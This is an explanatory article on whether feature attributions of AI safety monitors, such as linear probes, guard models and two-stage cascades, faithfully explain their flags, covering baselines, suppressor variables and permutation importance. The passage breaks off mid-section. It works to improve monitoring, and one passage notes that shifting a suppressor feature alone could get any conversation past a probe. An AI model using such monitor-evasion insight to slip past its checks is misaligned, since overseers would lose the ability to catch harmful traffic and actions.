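# Can feature attributions of safety monitors be trusted as explanations?

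## What a safety monitor computes and how a flag is attributed

A safety monitor is a program that scores the inputs, outputs or internal activations of an AI model, called the monitored model, for risk. Developers of large language models use monitors to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and harmful actions by agents (models that act through tools such as email, file systems or payment services). A score above a chosen threshold is a flag, which leads to blocking or to review by an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system.

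An overseer who sees only "0.86, flagged" learns little about why the monitor flagged the input. Feature attribution is one way to provide more information. It divides the score among the input's features, such as words or single coordinates of an activation, and gives each a number for its contribution. Whether those numbers are correct, and what exactly they measure, depends on what the monitor computes.

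### Probes, text classifiers and guard models

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. At every token, each layer of the model computes an activation, a vector that often has thousands of numbers and that serves as input to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has one weight per coordinate and a constant:

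s(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h is the activation, d the number of its coordinates, w the weights and b the intercept. The score s is a logit, which can be any real number. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. To find w and b, developers run labelled conversations through a model, store the activations, and fit a logistic regression to the activations and labels.

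Probes need almost no extra compute because they score activations that the monitored model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B that were about as accurate as medium-sized language-model monitors and used roughly a millionth of the compute. But blocking requires a low false positive rate, and at a rate of 1% the best probe caught 43% of the cases it should have caught, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter.

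A monitor must produce one score for a conversation that can run to thousands of tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages a linear probe's logits over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one stray token cannot flag a whole exchange. An attention probe computes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, so its score is not a linear function of the activations.

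Text classifiers work from the words alone and need no access to the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues built some by replacing the last layer of a language model with a linear classification head and retraining the whole model on labelled examples. They also prompted an ordinary language model with the monitoring task, without retraining it, and compared the probabilities it gave to two possible verdicts. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, the OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) name prompted language models and logistic-regression probes as two common approaches and test a hybrid of them. They gave the model a passage together with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and fitted a probe to the resulting activations. These activations come from a model answering a monitoring question, so they can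 differ a good deal from those of the model that wrote the passage.

Guard models, such as the open models Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, are language models trained specifically for safety work. A guard takes in a prompt, a response or an agent's whole trajectory (the record of its messages, tool calls and results) and generates a label such as "unsafe". Some guards also generate reasons, but this text is not a decomposition of the numerical score behind the label. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compute such a score as the guard's logit for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe". An attribution method would divide up this difference.

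### What the laboratories run

Google and Anthropic have both used activation probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested linear, attention and several newer probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing instances of Gemini. They also studied a cascade that allows a prompt if its probe score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision to a prompted language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

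Anthropic similarly uses two stages to defend against cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5.1, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained as a classifier. The classifier and probe together determine whether to block. This design is based on the system of Cunningham and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes as a linear probe that screens everything and an ensemble of probe and classifier that makes the final judgment. In a shadow deployment on production traffic, where flags have no effect on users, that system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and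 Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also uses large language models for offline monitoring, and as of September its main pipeline for this ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

Cascades complicate attribution because two different computations can contribute to one flag. An attribution of the first-stage probe's score explains why an exchange went to the second stage. If the second-stage model then determined the outcome, that attribution explains the block only in part, or not at all. The two stages may also score different properties. Anthropic's first-stage cyber probe detects traffic related to cybersecurity, much of which is presumably innocent. An attribution to security vocabulary could therefore explain this probe's score accurately and still be a poor reason for blocking anyone.

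### Three meanings of "why was this flagged?"

An overseer who asks why a monitor raised a flag may have any of these questions in mind:

- What moved the monitor's score? This concerns the monitor's arithmetic, and attribution methods address it directly.
- What drove the monitored model's behavior? This is a causal question about another system, or at least about other parts of the same one.
- What in the situation indicates risk? This concerns the world: who could come to harm, and through what.

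These are easy to confuse. Jiao and Anderson's study shows how they differ with a pair of trajectories from TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling agents. In both trajectories, a user provides credentials and the agent calls a function that logs in to Twitter. In the safe version, the function's description names and explains its two inputs, the username and the password. In the unsafe version, the inputs are named only "u" and "p", with no explanation. All the messages and the agent's final action are byte-for-byte identical in the two versions.

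Jiao and Anderson ran 180 pairs of this general kind through general-purpose language models and projected the activations onto a single direction estimated from other pairs. At the best layer of one model, Qwen3-4B, the unsafe member of the pair scored higher 98% of the time. The difference in score came from the stripped description of the tool the agent calls. When they made the same edit to a tool the agent never calls, ranking accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance.

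The stripped description cannot have caused the agent's behavior, because the edit came after the agent had acted and nobody reran the agent. An interface without names makes it easier to put a password where a public username belongs, so the hazard is real in principle. But the label "unsafe" records a hazard that TraceSafe specifies, and no one observed a leak.

Three open guard models are the opposite case. They scored the same pairs no better than chance, although a linear direction in their own activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The evidence of risk was in the input and in the guards' activations, but it did not reach the output in usable form. An exact attribution would correctly explain such a guard's score, but the score would still miss the hazard.

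The meaning of a flag also depends on what the monitor was trained to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A worried patient's question about a drug dose fits that description. A flag from such a probe therefore indicates high stakes, and the best possible attribution would list signs of high stakes. An overseer who took those for signs of wrongdoing would be misreading a monitor that worked as intended.

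An answer to any of the three questions is faithful if it matches what the explained system computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a reader. Suppose a probe responds to "please" because the harmful examples in its training data happened to be unusually polite. An attribution that puts its weight on "please" would be faithful but implausible, while one that puts its weight on "nerve agent" would be plausible but unfaithful. An overseer who sees only the attribution can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

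Explanations can also be local or global. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of attribution methods, distinguishes local explanations of one particular prediction from global explanations that approximate a model's overall logic. In a linear probe, the weights w are global because they are the same for every input, while the contributions to one score are local. A coordinate can have the largest weight in the probe and still contribute nothing to a particular flag, because its value on that input is ordinary. Someone reviewing a flag therefore needs a local explanation, while someone auditing the monitor before deployment mostly wants a global one, and often builds it by averaging many local attributions.

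### Four ways to divide a score

Wang and colleagues define a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d importance scores. They note that this leaves the problem underdetermined. There are d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit.

Researchers narrow the choice by imposing conditions. The most important one for monitors is additivity, which Wang and colleagues call completeness. It requires the contributions to sum to f(x) − f(r), where the baseline r is a reference input with which the method compares x. This removes one degree of freedom and leaves d − 1. For example, if a three-feature input scores 2.5 above the baseline, then (2.0, 0, 0.5), (0, 0, 2.5) and (100, −100, 2.5) are all additive. If a dashboard advertises "complete" attributions, that therefore guarantees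 only their sum, not the individual contributions. Wang and colleagues add further conditions, such as assigning zero to any feature the model does not depend on, but they caution that such axioms may still not be enough to yield a meaningful explanation.

Four methods come up often. In each formula, x_j is the value of feature j in the input and r_j is its value in the baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies the value of a feature by the slope of the score along that feature:

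x_j × ∂f/∂x_j

or, with a baseline other than zero, (x_j − r_j) × ∂f/∂x_j, with the slope taken at x. One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all features at once, which makes the method cheap. It uses the slope at a single point, though, and if the function bends between r and x the contributions will not add up to the difference in score.

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

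(x_j − r_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (r + α(x − r)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point r + α(x − r) moves from r to x. Each feature's contribution is its part of the line integral of the gradient along this path, so for a smooth function the contributions sum to f(x) − f(r). In practice, a program averages the gradient at tens or hundreds of points on the line.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a fair way for players to share what they win together. Let v(S) be the score when the features in a set S have their input values and all the others have their baseline values. The contribution of feature j is

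Σ over all S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S have switched from their baseline values to their input values before feature j does, if the features switch one at a time in random order. The second is the change in score when j then switches. In any order the changes sum to f(x) − f(r), so their averages do too, which makes the attributions additive. With d features there are 2^d sets, too many to evaluate for an activation with thousands of coordinates, so practitioners sample orders.

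Occlusion, an ablation of one feature at a time, keeps only the last step of that procedure:

f(x) − f(x with x_j replaced by r_j)

Occlusion takes d + 1 evaluations and is easy to explain, but its contributions need not add up to the features' combined effect. If either of two words alone would be enough for a flag, removing just one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a contribution of zero.

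### Why agreement on a linear probe is no evidence

For a linear probe, f(x) = w·x + b, all four formulas give feature j the same attribution, w_j(x_j − r_j). The slope along feature j is w_j at every point, so gradient times input, taken from the baseline, gives this value. Integrated gradients does too, because the average of a constant slope is that slope. Switching feature j from r_j to x_j changes the score by w_j(x_j − r_j) whatever values the other features have. Occlusion makes one such switch, and the Shapley formula averages the changes from such switches using probabilities that sum to one, so both give the same value.

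When all four attribution methods produce matching charts for a linear probe, the match is not evidence that the chart is a good explanation. The match follows from algebra, so it would be just as exact for a probe with random weights or one that had learned to recognize which contractor wrote the training examples. At most, it shows that the four programs have no bugs and used the same baseline.

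That last condition matters a lot. Take a probe with three features, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and the input x = (1.2, 0.4, 1.6). The score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. Here are the contributions for three baselines.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
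| (0.2, 1.4, 0.6) | −1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The input, the probe and the score of 1.8 are the same in every row, but feature 2 goes from irrelevant, to the second most important reason for the flag, to a reason against it. No row contains an error. In the first baseline, feature 2 has the same value as in the input, so it contributes nothing to the difference in score. In the second, its value is 1.4, and because its weight is negative, the drop to 0.4 raises the score by 1.0. With the zero baseline, feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.4, which lowers the score.

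Explaining why a conversation scored 1.8 requires a baseline to compare it with. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce a raw activation of all zeros, so a comparison with that baseline is hard to interpret. The average activation over ordinary traffic gives a comparison with a typical conversation, but in a cybersecurity monitor, much of the resulting attribution may only reflect that the conversation is about security. The average over harmless security conversations would remove most of that and leave what distinguishes the conversation from legitimate work on the same topic, which is probably closer to what a reviewer wants to know. A reviewer who does not know which baseline was used cannot interpret the sign or size of a contribution.

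The perfect agreement also depends on the function being linear, as the logit is. A dashboard might attribute the probability instead. For the same probe and the first baseline, the probability rises from 0.332 to 0.858, and the methods divide this difference of 0.526 as follows (all of them give feature 2 zero):

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.243 | 0.061 | 0.304 |
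| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| Shapley values | 0.431 | 0.095 | 0.526 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.072 | 0.480 |

The only change is that the score now passes through the logistic function. In this small case, the ranking of the attributions stays the same, but their sizes change, and two of the four methods no longer account for the whole difference. The logistic function is nearly flat at high probabilities, so the slope at the input understates how much the score has changed.

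Attention probes, text classifiers and guard models are far more nonlinear than this. A linear probe is too when the features are words. It is linear in the activation, but the activation is a very complicated function of the text, so any attribution to words has to pass through the whole language model. The exact formula w_j(x_j − r_j) applies only to the coordinates of the activation.

### An exact decomposition with 2,560 terms

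Jiao and Anderson applied this arithmetic to a working monitor called TACIT. It feeds an agent's complete trajectory through Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and applies a linear probe to the activation of layer 22, which has 2,560 coordinates. They trained it on six benchmarks of agent trajectories labeled safe or unsafe. On test trajectories from the same benchmarks, the probe reached a mean macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight) of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best open guard. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the plain probe scored 62.6 against 61.1, so it had little advantage on kinds of trajectory it hadn't been trained on.

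For the decomposition they used matched pairs. One set contrasted unsafe with safe tool use, as in the Twitter example. In the other, the two members shared a scenario, a set of tools and a user profile, and one contained harmful content while the other did not. The contribution of coordinate j to the difference between the members of a pair is

a_j = u_j (x_j⁺ − x_j⁻)

where u_j is the probe's weight, x_j⁺ the coordinate's value for the unsafe member and x_j⁻ its value for the safe one, both after rescaling to the spread of the training data. This is w_j(x_j − r_j) again, with the safe twin as the baseline. The intercept cancels, and the 2,560 terms sum exactly to the difference between the two logits.

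Jiao and Anderson averaged the terms over 30 tool-use pairs and 258 harmful-content pairs, none of which were used to train the probe. Counting from the largest contribution, 23 coordinates make up half of the total difference for unsafe tool use, and 16 make up half for harmful content. The 23 tool-use coordinates carry 10.9% of the harmful-content difference, and the 16 content coordinates carry 0.7% of the tool-use difference. The probe thus came to weight largely separate coordinates for the two kinds of risk, even though its training examples were labeled only as safe or unsafe.

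This explains what moved the score as well as any attribution can, because it is exact and the safe twin is a baseline with a clear meaning. An overseer should still be careful about applying it to a single flag. Coordinates that account for half of the difference leave out the other half, and because some terms can be negative, the positive terms may add up to far more than the total difference. The counts describe averages over pairs, so the leading coordinates for a particular trajectory may differ. A flag in real use also has no safe twin, so the reviewer would have to use another baseline, such as the training average, and would get a different list.

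The decomposition also cannot show what drove the agent. TACIT computes everything, including the 23 coordinates, from the activations of its own Qwen3-4B and does not use the agent's. Some of the trajectories Jiao and Anderson tested it on came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, OpenAI models with entirely separate internals.

The coordinates also have no names. An overseer who received this attribution in full would get a list of 2,560 index numbers, each with its exact contribution, and would not be able to interpret it. Tillman and Mossing note that activations are not interpretable in advance the way a written verdict is. Jiao and Anderson could label one group of coordinates "tool use" and the other "harmful content" because they had already sorted the pairs by type of risk. For a flag of unknown type, an overseer who wants a readable explanation has to trace the contributions back to the words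 of the text, or rewrite the activation in terms of learned directions that people have managed to label. Both methods lose some of the exactness.

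## What the weights of a linear probe say about each input

Even if each of a probe's 2,560 coordinates had a name, its attributions could still mislead. A coordinate that has nothing to do with risk can have a large weight in an accurate probe and make a large contribution to a flag. Such a feature, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, carries no information about the target by itself, but a classifier can use it to cancel noise in another feature.

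### A feature that only cancels noise

Take a probe with two features. Let s stand for intent, with s = 1 for a harmful conversation and s = −1 for a harmless one, both equally common. Let n measure how much a conversation is about chemistry, relative to the average. Assume n is independent of s, so harmful intent is no more common in chemistry conversations than elsewhere. The features are

x₁ = s + n
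x₂ = n

A probe that used only x₁ could not separate intent from chemistry. With weights (1, −1), the score is x₁ − x₂ = s, which recovers intent exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though x₂ contains only the topic.

A harmful conversation with very little chemistry in it might have s = 1 and n = −2, which gives the input (−1, −2). Measured against the average conversation, (0, 0), x₁ contributes −1 and x₂ contributes +2. The attribution therefore credits the flag to the topic feature, x₂, and treats x₁, the only feature that reflects intent, as evidence against flagging. If the dashboard labeled x₂ "chemistry", an overseer might conclude that the monitor flags conversations for having too little chemistry.

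| Intent s | Topic n | Input | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | +2 | −1 |

The three harmful conversations have the same score but three different explanations. The contribution of x₂ is always −n, so it is +2 in both the first and last rows, although only one of those conversations is harmful.

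Comparing the flagged conversation with a harmless one on the same topic can remove the problem. With (−3, −2) as the baseline, the contributions are 2 and 0. Matching also protects the averages that Jiao and Anderson computed over matched pairs, because the differences within pairs on a coordinate that is independent of the label average roughly zero, whatever its weight. An overseer who compares a single flagged conversation with average traffic doesn't have this protection.

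### Weights and patterns

The standard account of this problem comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers on brain recordings and often read the weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue. They distinguish a classifier's weights, which describe how to extract a signal from the data, from its activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each feature. For a probe with score ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

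a = Σw / var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The product Σw simply lists the covariance of each feature with the score. In the example, Σ has var s + var n in its top left corner and var n in the other three places, so

Σw = (var s + var n − var n, var n − var n) = (var s, 0)

Dividing by var(ŝ), which equals var(s) here, gives (1, 0). These are the coefficients of intent in x₁ and x₂, so x₁ contains the full intent signal and x₂ contains none of it.

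If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the weights and the pattern point in the same direction. Otherwise they can differ by almost any amount. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first feature, but the noise in the two features is correlated, and the best possible weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The uninformative second feature has the larger weight, and that weight is positive, so an overseer can't screen out suppressors by ignoring small or negative weights.

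Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 features on a grid. They planted a signal in two corners and a stronger distractor that overlapped with it in one of them, then trained logistic regressions on 100 data sets of 1,000 examples each. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without regularization (a penalty on large weights) and 0.65 or 0.76 with the two usual penalties. For the patterns computed from the same classifiers, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner that contained only the distractor. Those weights recurred across data sets, so they would have passed a significance test.

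If a probe only partly cancels the topic, its score still varies with the topic, and topic features will show up in the pattern computed from that score. The pattern also includes anything else that accompanies harmful intent in the data, whether or not it is part of the harm. It removes features unrelated to the target, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining features matter.

### How the training method changes the weights

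Whether a probe's weights can be read as a pattern depends on how its developers trained it. The simplest method takes the average activation over harmful examples, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and uses the difference, Δμ, as the weights. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies Δμ by the inverse of Σ_W, the covariance within each class, which reduces the weight on directions where examples of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two methods with a family of probes:

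w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives nearly full noise cancellation, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They also derive that the pattern of the discriminant is proportional to Δμ, so a difference-in-means probe uses the pattern as its weights.

This reduces accuracy. Suppose that n in the chemistry example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and that the probe flags scores above zero. The family then gives the following results, with weights rescaled so that the first is 1.

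| Training | Weights | Score | Errors | Score when s = 1, n = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ close to 0 | (1, −1) | s | 0% | 1 |
| λ = 4 | (1, −0.5) | s + 0.5n | 16% | 0 |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | s + n | 31% | −1 |

The difference-in-means probe has weights that are easier to read, but it misses the conversation that needed explaining. The numbers in this example are extreme because x₂ measures the noise perfectly. In the milder example from Haufe and colleagues, the error rate works out to about 7% for the difference in means and 1% for the discriminant.

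Noise cancellation can fail if the noise starts to affect the inputs differently. If the topic affected x₁ only half as strongly in new traffic, so that x₁ = s + 0.5n, the weights (1, −1) would give a score of s − 0.5n. The probe would subtract too much noise, which would add error to the score.

Logistic regression, the usual choice for activation monitors, also learns to cancel noise. When the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, its weights approach those of the discriminant as the amount of data grows. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this no longer holds when there are fewer examples than coordinates and a plane can separate the classes perfectly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression then approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which, like the discriminant, is generally not a pattern.

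Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, also found that the weights of probes trained on language model activations did not point along the difference between the classes. Their probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning, copied into a run without such reasoning, would lead to the correct answer. To get directions that would push a model toward the correct answer, they therefore used the averages of the two classes instead of the probe weights. These probes were not safety monitors, but safety probes seem likely to behave similarly because the mathematics is the same. If they do, a list of their largest weights is a poor guide to where the classes differ.

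Safety monitoring research uses both kinds of probe. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes logistic regression and difference-in-means probes in a comparison of methods for detecting deception. Developers who need accuracy can keep the logistic probe and calculate its pattern separately, which takes almost no compute.

### Attribution methods with a suppressor in the data

The attributions in the chemistry example came from the exact formula for a linear probe, on which gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all agree. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a wider range of methods does. In their setup, the first feature is the class label plus noise and the second is only noise. The noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation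 c. The optimal weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

If the noise is uncorrelated, the suppressor's weight is zero and the problem disappears. The weight grows as the correlation strengthens and as the suppressor's variance shrinks relative to that of the noise it cancels. With a correlation of c = −0.8 and variances of s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

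Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the scores of perturbed inputs) and the common SHAP versions of Shapley values all assign non-zero importance to the suppressor. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and methods that delete or shuffle features. The activation pattern and a few other methods, including one that measures how much the average score varies with the value of a feature, assign it exactly zero. All the methods that assign it zero use the correlations in the data, but using them is not sufficient, since one of the SHAP versions that assign it non-zero importance uses them too.

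Wilming and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a linear function because its slope is constant. The correct contribution of the suppressor is w₂(x₂ − r₂), where r₂ is its baseline value. Their conclusion still holds, except that the contribution is zero when the input and the baseline have the same suppressor value, as in the matched conversations.

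An earlier benchmark shows the same division in a larger problem. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 data sets of 64-pixel images, trained linear classifiers on them, and scored each attribution method on how well it separated pixels related to the label from unrelated ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pattern-based methods approached 1, while LIME and two shuffling methods levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost always right.

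Patterns are less useful for explaining a particular flag. A pattern can be turned into an additive attribution by giving feature j the contribution w_j a_j ŝ. For the harmful conversation above, this gives the seemingly ideal values of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but w_j a_j is the same for every input, so all flags with the same score get identical explanations. Similarly, Wilming and colleagues found that pattern-based explanations of single images closely matched the average explanation and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. An auditor can still use these attributions to learn what a probe detects in general, but they give an overseer little of the information an attribution should provide for a decision about one conversation.

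### PatternLocal, a correction for non-linear models

Attention probes, text classifiers and guard models don't have a single weight vector to convert into a pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal for such cases. It starts from the local weights w that LIME or a similar method produces for one input. It then takes training examples, weights them by how close they are to that input, computes ŷ = w·x for each, and measures how each feature varies with the result:

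a_j = cov(x_j, ŷ) / (var(ŷ) + k)

The constant k keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples. The neighborhood and the local weights change from input to input, so the explanation can change too.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. An ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. Its slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the suppressor x₃ has a non-zero slope unless w₁ = w₂, and gradient-based methods then give it importance. PatternLocal gives x₃ no importance, because the covariance of x₃ with ŷ is var(d) × (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero.

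This derivation uses covariances from the whole data set, but the method is supposed to use those from a neighborhood. Among very close neighbors, the correlations between features fade, and the covariance matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. PatternLocal then returns the local weights it started with, including the weight on the suppressor. The neighborhood has to be wide enough to show which features share noise and narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold, and such a width may not exist.

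In tests on synthetic 64 × 64-pixel images, small shapes hidden in noise determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. PatternLocal did significantly better than all the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks. The exception was a task with moving shapes and correlated noise, where simple edge-detection filters matched or beat PatternLocal even though they ignore the classifier.

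The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are more mixed. The table gives the distance between the importance map and the true lesions, and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both. "Top" counts only features with importance above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Outside lesions, all | Outside lesions, top |
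|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

With all features included, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than integrated gradients. When the comparison was restricted to the top features, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients still placed a larger share of its importance inside the lesions on average. That share varied enormously between images. PatternLocal and LIME used image patches larger than single pixels, which limits how well they can match a lesion. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the main methods' settings on images with known answers, and nobody has such answers for a deployed monitor.

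PatternLocal would be harder to apply to text because it needs features that mean the same thing across examples. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that this requirement may not hold for user-generated content. The tenth word of one conversation, for instance, doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another. Each activation coordinate is the same feature in every input, so a non-linear probe might be a better candidate, but all the published tests use images.

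### Is a suppressor a false explanation?

Defenders of ordinary attributions can reasonably reply that an attribution that includes the suppressor is faithful to the monitor, because the suppressor does move the score. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target. The chemistry feature x₂ is important only in the first sense.

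The reply is correct as an answer to what moved the monitor's score. Changing x₂ from −2 to 0 with x₁ unchanged lowers the score from 1 to −1 and removes the flag. The pattern would be misleading here, because its zero for x₂ suggests that x₂ doesn't matter. Someone who found a way to raise x₂ without changing x₁ could get any conversation past this monitor. Developers looking for a probe's errors or ways to evade it should therefore examine its weights.

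The attribution is much worse as an account of what indicates risk. A value of −2 for x₂ is equally common among harmful and harmless conversations, so by itself it is not evidence either way. But the topic is informative in combination with x₁. An overseer who sees only x₁ = −1, and makes the same assumptions about n, should put the probability of harmful intent at 38%, down from 50%. Learning that x₂ = −2 raises it to 100%. The flag is justified because x₁ is higher than one would expect in a conversation with so little chemistry. That reason depends on both features together, but an additive attribution has to split it into one number for each, and an overseer who reads the numbers separately will misunderstand both.

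Neither the weights nor the pattern shows what drove the monitored model's behavior, because the model may not use either coordinate. There is some evidence that the difference in means is closer to what the model uses. Sadeghi and Becker added directions from their family of directions to the activations of three language models, and compared how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment with how strongly adding it changed the models' behavior. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that changed behavior most were closer to the difference in means than the best detectors were. The probe that detects a property best is therefore usually a poor choice for finding what to change in the model.

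A monitoring team can guard against the most common misreading by displaying each coordinate's pattern value next to its contribution. The team can compute pattern values without labels, using the covariance of each coordinate with the score over a sample of traffic. A coordinate with a large contribution and a pattern value near zero is probably a suppressor, and the overseer should read it together with the features whose noise it cancels.

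## Importance scores from shuffling or deleting correlated inputs

An auditor can also test which features a monitor depends on without examining its weights. The most common way is to shuffle one feature's values across many inputs and measure how much worse the monitor performs. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced this measure, called permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. It works for any monitor because it requires only inputs, labels and scores. However, it can be badly misleading when features are correlated, as words and activation coordinates usually are.

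The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the monitor on a set of labeled conversations and add up its loss, a measure of its errors.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the conversations and leave every other feature in place.
3. Run the same monitor, without retraining it, on the altered inputs.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.

In symbols, the importance of feature j is

VI_j = Σ_i [ L(y_i, f(x_i^(π,j))) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

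Here L is the loss, y_i is the label of conversation i, and x_i^(π,j) is its features after the shuffle π replaces the value of feature j. Because a single shuffle can make the importance score too high or too low by chance, auditors should average over several.

### Inputs the monitor never saw

Shuffling one of two correlated features produces combinations that don't occur in the data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Similarly, if a monitor for agents used the amount of money transferred and whether the agent has a payment tool, shuffling the amounts would create large transfers by agents without a payment tool. The importance score would then partly measure how the monitor extrapolates beyond its training data.

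Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism with two features, x₁ and x₂, that have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depends only on x₁. They trained random forests on 200 points, and the predictions followed x₁ closely where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also varied with x₂. Each decision tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf, which is a box in feature space. A box that covers an empty corner must also include training points from outside it, and it can extend along either feature to include them. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into these corners, which changes their predictions and makes x₂ appear important although it is irrelevant to the outcome.

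Neural networks instead make erratic predictions in the empty corners. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on such correlated data, and the networks disagreed much more there than near the data. Shuffling a feature moves inputs into these corners, where the erratic predictions raise the loss and therefore the feature's importance score.

An auditor can't tell from a high score whether the feature matters on ordinary traffic or only on inputs that nobody could send. The score is arguably still faithful, since the monitor does respond to x₂ on those inputs. Its response to strange inputs also matters somewhat for safety because attackers write them deliberately, but a random shuffle simulates an attacker poorly.

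### Ten features with known coefficients

To measure the bias, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the right answer:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε

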